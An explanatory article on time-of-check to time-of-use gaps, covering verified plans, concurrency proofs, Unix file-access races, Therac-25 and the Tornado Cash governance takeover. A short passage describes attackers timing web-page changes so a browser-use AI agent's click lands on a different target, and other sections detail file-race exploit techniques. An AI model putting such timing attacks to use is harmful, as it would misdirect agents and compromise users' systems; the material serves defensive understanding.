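# Time-of-check to time-of-use gaps between verifying a plan and executing it

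## How a correct proof can fail to cover the action it approved

A time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap is the interval between when a program checks whether an action is safe and when the action takes effect. If something relevant changes during that interval, the program acts on an outdated result. The term comes from operating-system security, but the gap exists wherever checking and acting are separate steps, as when a robot plans a route and then drives it.

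Even a mathematical proof, which is about the strictest check there is, leaves a gap between verifying a plan and executing it. An agent that acts only after proving that an action is safe or will reach its goal can therefore reason without error and still do the wrong thing.

Suppose a software agent has to pay 100 from an account. It reads the balance, finds 120, and proves that the payment will go through and leave the account in credit. Before the payment runs, another process withdraws 50, leaving 70. Depending on the bank's rules, the payment then either bounces or leaves the account at −30. In both cases, the agent misses the goal it had proved it would reach.

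### The theorem and the payment

Write result(a, x) for the situation that follows when the agent performs action a in situation x, where a situation is the complete state of the world at an instant. The notation is a trimmed version of one that McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, developed for this sort of agent: a "reasoning program" that searches for a strategy it can prove will solve its problem and, on finding one, executes it. The payment proof has the form

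For every situation x: if P(x), then G(result(a, x)).

Here P is "the balance is at least 100", a is "move 100 to the payee", and G is "the payee has the 100 and the account is in credit". P is a *premise*, a condition the proof assumes about the world, the plan or a tool.

In the situation at the time of check, s, the balance is 120, so P(s) is true and G(result(a, s)) follows. No later withdrawal can change what was true in s. The implication also holds for every situation, including those with a balance of 70, where its condition is false and nothing follows from it. But the agent pays in a later situation s′, at the time of use, and to get G(result(a, s′)) it would need P(s′), which is false. The *window* is the interval between the two times, and the agent has used a conclusion about s as though it also held for s′.

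So rechecking the proof will find no mistakes. A more thorough proof may even make the problem worse if it takes longer to find. If the agent reads the balance as 120 and then spends an hour searching for a proof, that hour is part of the window in which the balance can change without the agent noticing.

### Changed premises and changed bindings

The withdrawal made a premise false, but a plan can also fail when every stated premise stays true and the instruction comes to refer to something else. Suppose the order reads "pay 100 to the first payee on the list", and somebody adds a new payee at the top between the check and the payment. The balance is still 120, so the payment succeeds, but the money goes to the new payee. The change is in the *binding*, which is what an action's name, path, address or screen position refers to at a given moment.

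*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday case from the Forbes homepage, involving a browser-use agent, a language-model program that operates web pages. The agent picks a spot to click, an advertisement loads over part of that area while the model is working out its next step, and the click lands on the advertisement. The paper defines the vulnerability as a change to the page between check and use that gives the same action a different target.

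Jiang and colleagues count values as targets too, so they treat an out-of-date price or account balance as a changed binding. It seems better to separate out-of-date values from changed bindings, because they need different fixes. Writing the payee's account number into the order, instead of a position on a list, fixes the binding but doesn't help if a withdrawal has lowered the balance. The distinction would disappear if the proof included "the first payee on the list is the landlord" as an explicit premise. People who write plans rarely think to add this premise, since the instruction looks the same before and after the list changes.

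Many changes between the check and the payment do not invalidate the proof. The account holder may register a new postal address, or a deposit of 30 may arrive. The deposit changes the balance that the agent read, but the balance is still at least 100, so the payment goes ahead as proved. Testing only whether anything has changed is therefore a poor guide to danger, because on a busy account or a live web page something nearly always has.

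### The frame assumption

McCarthy and Hayes ran into the underlying difficulty with a plan to telephone somebody by looking up the number in the book and then dialing it. They wrote down seven premises, including that the caller has a telephone and that the other person is at home, but could not prove from them that the conversation would take place. It followed from the premises that the caller had the telephone at the start, but not that the caller still had it after looking up the number.

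They repaired the proof by adding a hypothesis that looking up a number does not change such facts, and called the repair ad hoc. It also scales badly, because n actions and m changeable facts might require mn separate statements, each saying that a particular action does not affect a particular fact. They proposed, as one solution, listing what each action changes, "all others being presumed unchanged". The difficulty is known as the frame problem, and the presumption is the frame assumption.

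Suppose the payment plan now has two steps, looking up the payee's account number and then paying. The frame statement that looking up a number does not change the balance is correct, and it remains correct after the withdrawal. But the agent needs the stronger claim that the balance does not change *while* it looks up the number, which depends on what everybody else with access to the account does. The two claims are easy to confuse because the expression result(a, x) does not represent anybody else's actions.

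McCarthy and Hayes saw this limitation. They noted that many processes go on simultaneously, and that no formalism developed at the time allowed proofs that parallel programs were correct. They also listed ways the telephone plan could fail (a torn-out page, a dead phone system, a person suddenly taken ill) and observed that excluding every possible failure by name is impractical because one can always think of more. They suggested a logical operator meaning "normally", which would let the program conclude only that the call would probably succeed, but warned that the idea was very tentative and might prove useless.

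The same assumption underlies the definition of these gaps in *Mind the Gap* (2025), where a language-model agent assumes that its environment has stayed the same between one action and the next. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), describes *Mind the Gap* as the first dedicated study of these gaps in such agents.

### Stable premises

The frame assumption is stronger than the payment requires. The balance can change, as long as it is at least 100 when the payment runs. If the bank lets other processes deposit but not withdraw, "at least 100" will still be true at that point. This makes it a *stable premise*, one that no change permitted to other processes can make false. "Exactly 120" is not stable under the same rule, because any deposit would make it false.

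The idea goes back to work on parallel programs in the 1970s. In *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, Owicki and Gries (1976) write {P} S {Q} to mean that if P is true before statement S runs, Q is true once it finishes. They prove each process correct as though it ran alone, then check whether any statement of another process could falsify an assertion used in that proof. Their example has the same form as the deposit example. If another process adds 1 to x, "x ≥ y" stays true but "x = y" becomes false.

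With this method, nobody has to consider every order in which the two programs might interleave. One checks each assertion in one program's proof against each assignment in the other program. If a pair fails, either the program is wrong or the proof assumes more than it needs. In the second case, Owicki and Gries recommend weakening the assertion until the other program no longer interferes with it, for example by changing "exactly 120" to "at least 100".

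A withdrawal of 50 can fail the test, but the method lets the prover use the withdrawal's own precondition. If a process withdraws 50 only when the account holds at least 150, at least 100 always remains, so the payment's proof still holds. However, that process now has its own gap between testing for 150 and withdrawing the 50.

Jones (1983) points out in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* that methods for isolated programs assume a variable keeps the value the program last gave it. Jones makes this assumption explicit in the specification as a *rely-condition*, which can also express a weaker assumption. A rely-condition relates an earlier state to a later one and limits how the environment may change the state in between. For example, if b is the balance now and b′ is the balance later, b′ = b forbids any change, while b′ ≥ b allows only deposits.

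Each process also has a *guarantee-condition* on its own changes, and each one's guarantee must imply the other's rely-condition. A process that may withdraw money cannot guarantee b′ ≥ b, so the specifications reveal the conflict with the payment before anyone writes either program. This was Jones's advantage over Owicki and Gries, whose test needs the finished proofs. But if other processes break the rely-condition, the specification does not constrain what the program does.

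*Deriving Laws for Developing Concurrent Programs in a Rely-Guarantee Style* (2021) defines a set of states p as stable under a relation r if r(p) ⊆ p, which means that any step r allows from inside p ends inside p. Any number of such steps therefore also ends inside p. In the payment example, the balance is still at least 100 however many deposits occur and however long the window lasts.

*Compositional Verification of Concurrency Using Past-Time Temporal Epistemic Logic* (2025) shows that joining two stable conditions with "and" or "or" gives another stable condition, but that a consequence of a stable condition need not be stable. On the deposit-only account, "at least 140" is stable and implies "not exactly 130", which is unstable on its own because a deposit of 10 turns 120 into 130. An agent that has established a stable condition should therefore keep that condition as its premise,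 rather than a weaker fact derived from it.

### Four causes

The withdrawal is only one way for an approval to lapse, and the others break the argument in different places.

The world may change even if no other agent is involved. For example, if the bank takes a monthly charge of 25 at midnight, the balance falls to 95 and P is then false.

Somebody may edit the plan after the agent verifies it. Suppose the agent approves a payment of 100, and a colleague then changes the amount on the order to 150. The balance is still 120 and P is still true, but the theorem was about action a, and the bank is now executing a′, which nobody has proved anything about. Re-reading the balance would not help.

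A tool's behavior may change after the proof is checked. To derive G, the agent also had to assume a description of the payment function, roughly "subtracts the amount stated and nothing else". That description is as much a premise as the balance, though it is probably in a manual and the agent treats it as background. If the provider starts adding a fee of 25, the account ends at −5, even though the order and opening balance are the same.

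Concurrent agents are the most awkward case. Suppose the process withdrawing 50 is a second agent, with its own proof that an account holding at least 50 can cover the withdrawal. At a balance of 120, both premises are true and both proofs are correct, but the account can cover only one of the two actions. A reviewer would find no error in either proof, and neither agent would find the conflict by proving its own claim more carefully.

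### Three responses on the same account

One response is to make the check and the payment a single *atomic* operation, meaning that nothing else can act between its parts. Owicki and Gries have a statement of this kind, "await B then S", which tests the condition B and runs the statement S as one indivisible action. With "await balance ≥ 100 then subtract 100", no other withdrawal can happen between the check and the subtraction. Owicki and Gries meant the statement as a device for reasoning, and considered it too powerful to implement efficiently as a general feature of a programming language.

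Databases offer something narrower, the *conditional write*, which takes effect only if a stated value is still what the writer last saw. AWS's *Optimistic locking with version number*, a guide to Amazon's DynamoDB database, describes doing this with a version number that goes up by one at every update. Suppose the agent reads a balance of 120 at version 7, and then the withdrawal leaves 70 at version 8. The agent sends the payment order "subtract 100, provided the version is still 7", and the database rejects it. The agent reads the balance again, finds 70, and has no proof that justifies paying 100.

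When a write is rejected because of a conflict, the guide's sample code, which manages a shop's stock of bananas, rereads the record and submits the same subtraction with the new version number. It never compares the quantity left with the quantity bought. If the same code managed the account, its second attempt would subtract 100 from 70, even though the version number matched and the write was atomic. The version number protects the premise only if the agent tested the premise against that version, so the agent has to redo the proof on every retry.

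Conditional writes are also stricter than they need to be. A deposit of 30 raises the version number and blocks a payment that would have been safe. AWS recommends the technique where conflicts are infrequent and retries take little work. The version covers only one record, so a write can still succeed after an edit to the order or a new fee unless the condition covers those as well. For updates to several items at once, AWS's *Best practices for handling concurrent updates in DynamoDB* suggests *transactions*, groups of operations that take effect as a whole or not at all. It also cautions that in global tables, which keep copies of the data in several regions, the last writer wins. A condition that held at one copy may therefore not determine the final value in every copy.

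The web has a counterpart in *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)* (Fielding and Reschke, 2014), which specifies requests that carry a precondition for the server to test before it applies the change. One purpose is to prevent a "lost update", which happens if the payment process computes 120 − 100 and writes back 20, erasing the withdrawal from the record. The balance then shows 20, although 150 has left an account that held 120. Jiang and colleagues argue, however, that browser agents have no atomic check-and-use at all, because a page's scripts and timers keep running and no standard mechanism lets an outside program freeze the page while the program decides. Both can be right, because a program that writes its own request can attach a condition to it, whereas an agent that clicks a button depends on whatever request the site's developers put behind it.

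Where no atomic operation is available, the agent can use *re-verification*, which means testing the premises or proving the claim again just before acting. For example, rereading the balance just before paying catches a withdrawal made earlier in the hour, but not one made between that reading and the payment. Re-verification has the large practical advantage of needing no cooperation from the bank or other agents, but it only shortens the gap between the check and the action.

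The remaining response is to prove the payment from a stable premise, which somebody has to make stable. The bank could suspend withdrawals, or it could place a hold of 100 on the account so that others can take out only 20. The withdrawal of 50 then fails and the payment succeeds. With a hold, the bank must still check for the 100 and reserve it in a single atomic step, or two agents could reserve the same money. But that step happens earlier, at a more convenient time, and the agent can then take as long as it likes.

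### How likely a change is

For re-verification, the length of the remaining window is what counts. Suppose that relevant changes arrive at random, at an average rate λ, independently of when the agent makes its check. Divide a window of length w into n short slices. Each slice has a chance of about λw/n of containing a change, so the chance that all of them are empty is about (1 − λw/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λw) as the slices shrink. The chance of at least one relevant change is then

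1 − e^(−λw).

If relevant changes occur once every ten hours on average, the chance of at least one during a one-hour window is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. For a one-second window, it is about 0.003%, or roughly one in 36,000. The rate λ includes only changes that would invalidate the proof, so it excludes deposits and new postal addresses.

A 0.003% chance may well be acceptable for a single payment. But over 100,000 payments, each with a one-second window, the chance that a relevant change occurs during at least one of those windows is about 94%.

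The formula also holds only if the timing of changes is independent of the check. Two jobs that both start at nine every morning will collide far more often than their average rates suggest, and the formula fails altogether when someone times a change deliberately. Jiang and colleagues consider an attacker who controls a website that the agent visits, including its scripts, timers and server responses, and schedules a small, plausible change to fall between check and use. In the account example, a person could get a notification when the agent approves a payment and withdraw 50 at that moment. Even if this happens only once a year, so that λ is tiny, the chance that the withdrawal falls inside the window is close to 1. Shortening the window helps only if the attacker can neither predict the check nor react to it in time.

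An attacker gains nothing from timing against a stable premise, provided the bank enforces the rule, because no permitted change can make the premise false. A conditional write also blocks the bad payment, but someone can still stall the agent by depositing 1 during every window. Each deposit raises the version number, so the payment never runs.

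## The Unix file-access race

Operating systems faced attackers who time their changes long before software agents existed. In the textbook Unix case, a privileged program calls one function to check whether a user may access a file, then calls another to open it. Both calls identify the file by its path, such as /tmp/report, and the user can make that path lead to a different file between the two calls.

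The program has to test whether the user may access a file because it has more privileges than the person running it. Unix normally runs a program with the privileges of whoever starts it. A program marked *setuid* runs with its owner's privileges instead, and the owner is often root, the account that can read and write everything. Suppose a printing program runs as root so it can write to the print queue. It should print only files that the user could read without its help. But if it opens whatever path the user supplies, it will open even the protected file of password hashes.

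In 1979 Unix gained a system call (a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system) for this situation. The call, access, reports whether the user who started the program could open the file at a given path without the extra privileges. If the user could, the program calls open on the same path. In terms of the payment proof, P is "the user may read the file at /tmp/report". The access call tests P in situation s, but open runs in a later situation s′ with root's privileges, so it succeeds whether or not P still holds. If the user replaces /tmp/report with a link to the password file between the two calls, the program opens the password file.

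### From memory addresses to path names

The flaw is older than the access call. Abbott, Chin and colleagues used the phrase "time-of-check to time-of-use" in *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems* (1976), which studied three commercial systems for the US National Bureau of Standards. In their example, a user asks the system to read data from a device into a buffer, and the system checks that the buffer lies in the user's own memory. The device is busy, so the request waits in a queue while the user's program keeps running. While the request waits, the program changes the buffer's address in it, and the system then writes the data over part of itself.

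One of the three systems, IBM's OS/MVT, followed what Abbott and colleagues describe as an "accidental-error" philosophy. It was designed to protect against users' common mistakes, with no explicit attempt to resist deliberate interference. A short window is tolerable under that philosophy because accidents seldom fall inside it. McPhee's 1974 definition of the problem, quoted in *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification* (Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues, 2008), already concerns deliberate changes.

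The written record of the file-access race starts late. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, looked for a description of the access-then-open race from between 1979 and 1992 and found none, although Brian Kernighan, Dennis Ritchie and others agreed that it was folklore by the late 1980s. A 1993 security advisory reported the race in xterm, a terminal program that could log a session to a file.

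Bishop and Dilger (1996) gave the first systematic treatment in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*. They trace the flaw to the 1976 study and a second project that reported in 1978, and they give two conditions for an exploitable race. The *programming condition* is that the program contains an interval between two calls, where the second relies on something the first established. The *environmental condition* is that an attacker can make that assumption false during the interval. The same program may therefore be safe on one machine and exploitable on another, depending on who can write to which directories.

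Whether the programming condition holds depends on how the calls identify the file. To find /home/ann/report, the kernel starts at the top of the directory tree and looks up home, then ann, then report, and it repeats this lookup for every call that uses the path. A *file descriptor* is a number that the kernel gives a program when it opens a file, and it stays attached to that file whatever happens to the name. Two calls that use the same path can therefore reach different files, which can't happen when both calls use the same descriptor.

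For the environmental condition, Bishop and Dilger define w(I, x) to be true if an untrusted user can change what x refers to during the interval I. They then prove that

w(I, d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f) = w(I, d₁) ∨ w(I, d₂) ∨ … ∨ w(I, dₙ) ∨ w(I, f),

where ∨ means "or". One directory that the attacker can alter, anywhere along the path, is enough to make the whole path unreliable. If every term is false, the path's binding is a stable premise, and the program can safely use the path twice. But a program that reads the file must also make sure that no untrusted user can rewrite its contents, because an attacker who can do that has no need to touch the name.

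Bishop and Dilger tested the approach on sendmail, a widely used mail server. Their prototype searched the source code for pairs of calls with the same path argument and reported 24 candidates. Most were false alarms, such as pairs on mutually exclusive branches, but five met the programming condition. In the worst case, sendmail read a file's permission settings by name before delivering mail to it, then applied those settings by name afterwards. A user who pointed the name at a different file between those two steps could make a confidential file readable. The next version of sendmail fixed this by applying the settings through a file descriptor on systems that had the necessary call.

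No tool of this kind can be perfect, because whether an arbitrary program has such a flaw is undecidable. *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems* (2005) lists 224 pairs of file-system calls that can lead to a successful attack, and its monitoring tools found new cases in familiar programs such as vi and emacs.

### Can a program check its way out?

A natural repair is to call access again after opening the file. An attacker who has swapped in the password file must now swap the harmless file back before the second check. The program could add a third check, or open the file twice and compare the results. Dean and Hu asked whether any such sequence could be safe, and proved that none can under these assumptions:

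- The program can determine the user's permission only through the path, and not through a descriptor.
- No call that checks permission also returns a descriptor, or some other unchangeable identifier, in the same atomic step.
- The attacker can win every race.

The proof represents the program's calls as a string such as "aoao", where a is a permission check and o is any other call. The attacker puts the permitted file in place just before each a and the forbidden file just after it. Every check then examines the permitted file, while every other call acts on the same forbidden file. The program gets consistent results, so it cannot detect the swaps. Adding more checks does not prevent the attack, because the attacker repeats the swaps around each one.

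The same argument applies beyond files. Suppose an agent makes its last check at time c and acts at time u. A change between c and u defeats the check. The agent can check again at c′, closer to u, but a change can still occur between c′ and u. Repeating the check narrows the window, as rereading the balance did, but cannot close it as long as the last check and the action are separate operations. A check after the action can also fail, because an attacker may have restored the original state by then.

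Dean and Hu got around their own theorem by dropping its third assumption. An attacker who can win one race might be unable to win fifteen in a row. Their program calls access and open once, then repeats both calls in k further rounds, each time confirming that it has opened the same file as before. It uses the file only if every round succeeds.

The sequence contains 2k + 2 calls. Each access must find the permitted file and each open must find the forbidden one, so the attacker has to make a switch in each of the 2k + 1 gaps between neighboring calls. If the attacker wins each race independently with probability p, the chance of winning all of them is about

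p^(2k+1).

The program's work grows in proportion to k while the attacker's chance of success shrinks exponentially, the same tradeoff as with longer keys in cryptography. Dean and Hu suggested k = 7. With p = 0.1, the top of the range they had observed, the attacker's chance is 0.1^15, or 10^(−15).

The approach also requires that opening a file repeatedly does no harm. This is usually true of ordinary files, though opening some tape devices rewinds the tape. The approach works because opening a file only prepares for its use, so the program can discard the descriptor if a later round fails. A payment has no similar preparatory step, so the scheme would be little use to the agent with the bank account even if the probabilities were right.

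### What the probabilities depended on

Dean and Hu measured p by attacking their own test program. With no extra rounds, they won 14 races in a million attempts on a single-processor FreeBSD machine, and one in 1.5 million on a similar machine running Linux. On a Sun workstation from the early 1990s they won 1,316 in a million. Their explanation was that an operating system still lets one process run for tens of milliseconds before switching to another, while faster processors get far more done in that time, so both calls usually finish before the attacker gets a turn. This doesn't help if the attacker has a processor to itself. On a machine with two processors, they won 117,573 times in a million. (At that rate, k = 7 gives about 10^(−14), slightly worse than the advertised figure but still tiny.)

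With even one extra round, they won no races, so they had no successes to fit a curve to. They then added pauses to the program to make it easier to attack. With predictable pauses, the attacker could stay synchronized with the program and won nearly every time, even for moderately large k. With random-length pauses, successes on Linux fell from 99,992 in 100,000 attempts at k = 0 to 43,479 at k = 1 and 550 at k = 5. The random-pause results are good evidence that the chances multiply as in the formula when the attacker can't tell what the program is doing, but much weaker evidence of what p would be against an attacker who can.

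The following year, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) found an attack, in a reply whose title also begins *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*. Because the attacker in the printing example chooses the path, the attacker can supply one that takes the kernel a long time to resolve. The privileged program then has to wait for the disk during each call, which gives the attacker plenty of time to act. The attacker can also detect from outside the program when each call has begun, so random pauses between calls no longer hide their timing.

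Against k = 7, Borisov and colleagues succeeded in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and all 100 on Solaris. Against k = 100, they still succeeded in 22 of 100 trials on Linux, 83 on Solaris and all 100 on FreeBSD. With longer paths, they succeeded in 83 of 100 trials on Linux at k = 1,000. They also attacked a version of the defense in which the program randomizes the order of its calls, and succeeded in 19 to 88 of 100 trials, depending on the system.

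Dean and Hu's formula still holds. At k = 1,000 the attacker has to win 2,001 races, and if the races are independent, an 83% success rate implies p of about 0.9999. At p = 0.1 the chance of success would have been 10^(−2001). The mistake was to treat p as a property of the machine that could be measured once, when the attacker could strongly influence it. Hu accepted the result, writing on his publications page that the scheme had been "beautifully and thoroughly demolished". Around the same time, Wei and Pu also challenged the old assumption in *File-based Race Condition Attacks on Multiprocessors Are Practical Threat*, showing that additional processors make an attacker much less dependent on lucky scheduling.

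Tsafrir and colleagues thought the idea was still worth saving. They noticed that Dean and Hu's program resolves the entire path in every round, so a longer path means a longer delay between two checks of the same component. Their version finishes checking each component before moving to the next. With two checks per component, it visits the path f1/f2/f3 in the order f1, f1, f2, f2, f3, f3, while the older scheme visits f1, f2, f3, f1, f2, f3. It also follows symbolic links (files that redirect to another path) itself, one component at a time, instead of letting the kernel follow a whole chain. An attacker can therefore no longer lengthen the time between two checks of the same component by supplying a longer path.

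To test this, they gave the attacker an advantage no real attacker should have. The defending program announced each step in shared memory just before taking it, and up to six attacking processes watched the announcements on multiprocessor machines. The best attackers won nearly 6% of individual rounds. If a round takes time t and the attacker wins it with probability p, the expected time until k consecutive wins is roughly t/p^k. On the most vulnerable machine, this time was a little over a month for k = 7, 2.5 years for k = 8 and 53 years for k = 9.

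These times are extrapolated from the measured values of t and p. They also depend on where the files are stored. When Tsafrir and colleagues repeated the experiment over a network file system, the worst case for k = 9 fell to 0.8 years. They state that their evaluation doesn't prove robustness and that it assumes an attacker can't consistently slow down calls on a single path component. This assumption is more cautious and better tested than Dean and Hu's, but a new attack technique could still invalidate it.

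### What closes the window

The reliable fixes either eliminate the second lookup or ensure that it reaches the same file. The simplest is to open the file once and use its descriptor for every later operation. This requires system calls that accept descriptors, which Unix systems provide for many common operations, including reading a file's attributes and changing its owner or permissions. Like the account number in the payment order, a descriptor only determines the target, so another process with write permission can still change the file's contents while the program reads them.

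A file descriptor alone isn't enough to make the check that access was meant to make, because a user's permission to reach a file also depends on the directories above it. If file y is readable by everyone but sits in a private directory x, other users can't read it. A root program that opens y and then inspects the descriptor would see only y's own permissions and wrongly conclude that they can.

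Tsafrir and colleagues saw that a program could get around this by opening each directory in turn and checking the permissions recorded for the object it has opened. The first assumption of Dean and Hu's theorem then no longer holds, because the program doesn't judge permission by path, and the repeated, probabilistic rounds become unnecessary. They developed this method in a second paper, *Portably Preventing File Race Attacks with User-Mode Path Resolution*. The approach needs no new kernel features, but the program has to reproduce the kernel's permission rules correctly, and some file systems have access lists that the basic permission settings don't fully describe.

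Letting the kernel check permissions and open the file in one call is easier. The open call already does this, but it applies root's permissions rather than those of the user who started the program. Dean and Hu suggested an option, O_RUID, that would make it apply the user's. Without that option, a program can temporarily take on the user's identity, open the file and then restore its own privileges, but the calls for switching identity differ between Unix systems and can fail silently on some of them. Alternatively, the program can start a child process that permanently gives up its privileges, opens the file and passes back the descriptor. Borisov and colleagues timed this at 135 microseconds on Linux, compared with 30 for the broken scheme with k = 7 and 393 with k = 100. They considered it portable, but Tsafrir and colleagues disagreed because both dropping privileges and passing descriptors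 work differently across systems.

Even a single open call takes time, and Borisov and colleagues relied on changing links while a call was still in progress. Open is safe because the kernel checks permission on the file it has found and returns a descriptor for that same file. Similarly, open with the flags O_CREAT and O_EXCL creates a file only if the name is unused and fails otherwise, so a program does not need to check first.

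Restricted path resolution stops an attacker from redirecting the lookup. The flag O_NOFOLLOW makes open fail if the last component of the path is a symbolic link, but open still follows links earlier in the path. The openat call starts the lookup from a directory that the program already holds open, so changes above that directory can't redirect it. The openat2 call, added to Linux in 2020, can refuse symbolic links anywhere in the path or keep the lookup from leaving the starting directory. The kernel has to enforce these rules during the lookup, because the path could change between a program's own check and the open. None of these restrictions tests whether the user has permission, and a ban on symbolic links doesn't stop someone from substituting a different ordinary file.

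The most general solution is a file-system transaction, in which the program marks a group of calls and the kernel keeps other processes' changes from interfering with them. Access followed by open would then be safe as written. This solution is also the hardest to implement in the kernel, which has to track what each transaction has read and written and either block conflicting changes or undo the work. The research system QuickSilver had transactions, and so do some experimental versions of Linux. Microsoft added them to the Windows file system but now discourages their use, and no production Unix kernel has adopted them.

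Programmers therefore still have to choose the right calls, and they sometimes get it wrong. In December 2025 the maintainers of filelock, a Python library that programs use to avoid interfering with one another's files, disclosed a flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-68146. The library checked whether its lock file existed and then opened the path with a flag that empties the file. Between the two steps, another user of the same machine could place a symbolic link at that path, and the library would empty whichever of the victim's files the link pointed to. On Unix, the maintainers fixed the flaw by adding O_NOFOLLOW to the open call.

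## Therac-25 and Tornado Cash: plans changed after they were checked

Two unusually well-documented incidents resemble the example of the payment order that a colleague changed from 100 to 150 after its approval. In 1986 a radiation machine in Texas treated two patients with a mixture of an old prescription and a new one. In 2023 the members of an organization that runs on a blockchain voted for a program, but a different one ran.

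The Therac-25 was a radiation machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It treated shallow tissue with electrons and deeper tissue with X-rays, which it made by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode, so a safe treatment depended on the beam settings matching the turntable position. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) used lawsuits and regulators' files to reconstruct what happened when they did not match.

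### Eight seconds at Tyler

On March 21, 1986, a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for the ninth treatment of his back, a dose of 180 rads of electrons. The operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common mistake because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return several times to keep the other entries. The screen showed "verified" and then "beam ready", and she turned on the beam.

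The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested. The machine paused often, so the operator pressed the key to proceed. The video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so she could not know that the patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second, on an area about a centimeter across. The patient lost the use of his left arm and both legs, and died of complications five months later. On April 11 the same operator made the same correction for a man with skin cancer on his face, who died three weeks later.

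The software ran several tasks at once, which communicated through shared variables. The keyboard task stored the mode and energy in a two-byte variable. A task named Hand used one byte to position the turntable, while a routine named Datent used the other to look up the beam settings. The fatal sequence went like this:

1. The operator enters "x" and reaches the bottom of the screen, and the keyboard task sets a flag meaning that data entry is complete.
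2. Datent reads the X-ray mode, loads the X-ray beam settings and starts setting the bending magnets, which takes about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds, the operator moves up, changes "x" to "e" and returns to the bottom.
4. Hand reads the new mode and puts the turntable in the electron position.
5. Datent finishes with the magnets, finds the completion flag set and moves on, with the X-ray settings still loaded.

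AECL's programmer had anticipated edits during the eight seconds. A delay routine ran several times while the magnets were being set, and it was supposed to check for edits and abandon the setup if it found any. But it checked only while a second flag showed that magnet setting was in progress, and it cleared that flag at the end of its first run, so later runs did not check for edits. The completion flag was also flawed because it recorded only that the cursor had reached the bottom line, not whether it was still there.

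According to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the investigation, the word "verified" on the screen correctly indicated that the values set by hand on the machine matched those entered at the console. The system didn't compare either set of values with the beam settings that Datent had loaded. Operators had complained about slow data entry before AECL installed the first machine, according to the sidebar, and AECL responded by letting them copy values with the return key. That change helped operators make a whole correction within eight seconds.

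After the first accident, AECL engineers tested the machine for a day and couldn't reproduce the malfunction. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through the keystrokes with the operator and found that the malfunction depended on the speed of editing. He needed practice before he could type fast enough to trigger it at will. An AECL engineer couldn't reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

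The center had treated more than 500 patients in two years before the first accident, and then had two accidents in three weeks. The formula for changes that arrive at random would fit this case poorly, because the edit wasn't independent of the check. Reaching the bottom of the form started the magnets, and that was also a natural time to notice a typing mistake. As the operator got better at her job, more of her corrections probably fell inside the window.

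### The same fault behind a hardware interlock

An earlier machine, the Therac-20, had the same bug, but the bug never injured anyone. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that fuses and breakers on his center's Therac-20 tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class of students started using it. After the Tyler accidents, he traced the failures to unusual editing sequences and the same software error. Separate protective circuits monitored the electron beam's scanning and kept the beam from turning on when the error occurred. The machine also had mechanical interlocks.

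AECL did not duplicate all of these protections on the Therac-25 and relied more on software. Its 1983 safety analysis left out residual software errors, yet put the probability of "Computer selects wrong mode" at 4 × 10^(−9). Leveson and Turner found no justification for this figure in the report.

The Therac-20's circuits tested the physical condition that mattered and held the beam off while that condition was false. They worked without information about the prescription or when anyone had changed it. The check was therefore part of the action, whereas Datent's reading of the mode was at least eight seconds old when the beam came on.

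AECL fixed the Tyler bug by clearing the magnet flag only after all the magnets were set, and by adding a variable that showed when the cursor had left the bottom line. It also added hardware, including an interlock that confirmed the target was in place for X-rays and a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. The original system had needed three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. Hardware protection is worth less if it depends on the software it is meant to back up. Leveson observed in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

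The overdose at Yakima, Washington, on January 17, 1987, had a different cause. The operator had turned the turntable to a position used for lining up the patient, then ordered it back. While the machine waited, its setup routine ran several hundred times, adding 1 to a one-byte variable on each pass. A nonzero value made another task check the turntable's position. But a byte holds only values from 0 to 255, so the variable returned to zero on every 256th pass and the other task skipped the check. The operator's command coincided with one of those passes, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong place.

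The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. He died that April of complications from the overdose, although he also had terminal cancer. AECL corrected the software by setting the variable to a constant nonzero value instead of incrementing it. Nobody had edited the prescription, so repairing the Tyler bug alone would not have prevented the accident. However, an AECL quality assurance manager said that the full set of hardware and software changes planned after Tyler, which AECL hadn't yet installed, would have prevented it.

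### The Tornado Cash vote

Tornado Cash is a service on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes users' deposits to obscure where the money came from. Holders of its TORN tokens govern it by vote, an arrangement called a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO). A proposal is a program stored at an address on the blockchain. Members vote on that address, and if the proposal passes, the governance program runs whatever code is then at the address, giving that code the governance program's authority over votes and tokens.

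Voting alone can leave days between checking a proposal and executing it. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, notes that some organizations also impose a delay between accepting a proposal and executing it. The delay gives members time to react to a bad decision, but it also gives an attacker more time to change the plan.

On May 20, 2023, Tornado Cash's members approved a proposal that was supposed to penalize cheating participants. The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023) reported that it was purportedly the same as an upgrade the members had passed before, but the proposer had added a function that let the proposal's program delete itself. At the time, Ethereum let a deleted program's creator put different code at the same address under certain conditions, and the attacker did so. When the governance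 program ran the proposal, the new code gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, compared with roughly 700,000 legitimate ones.

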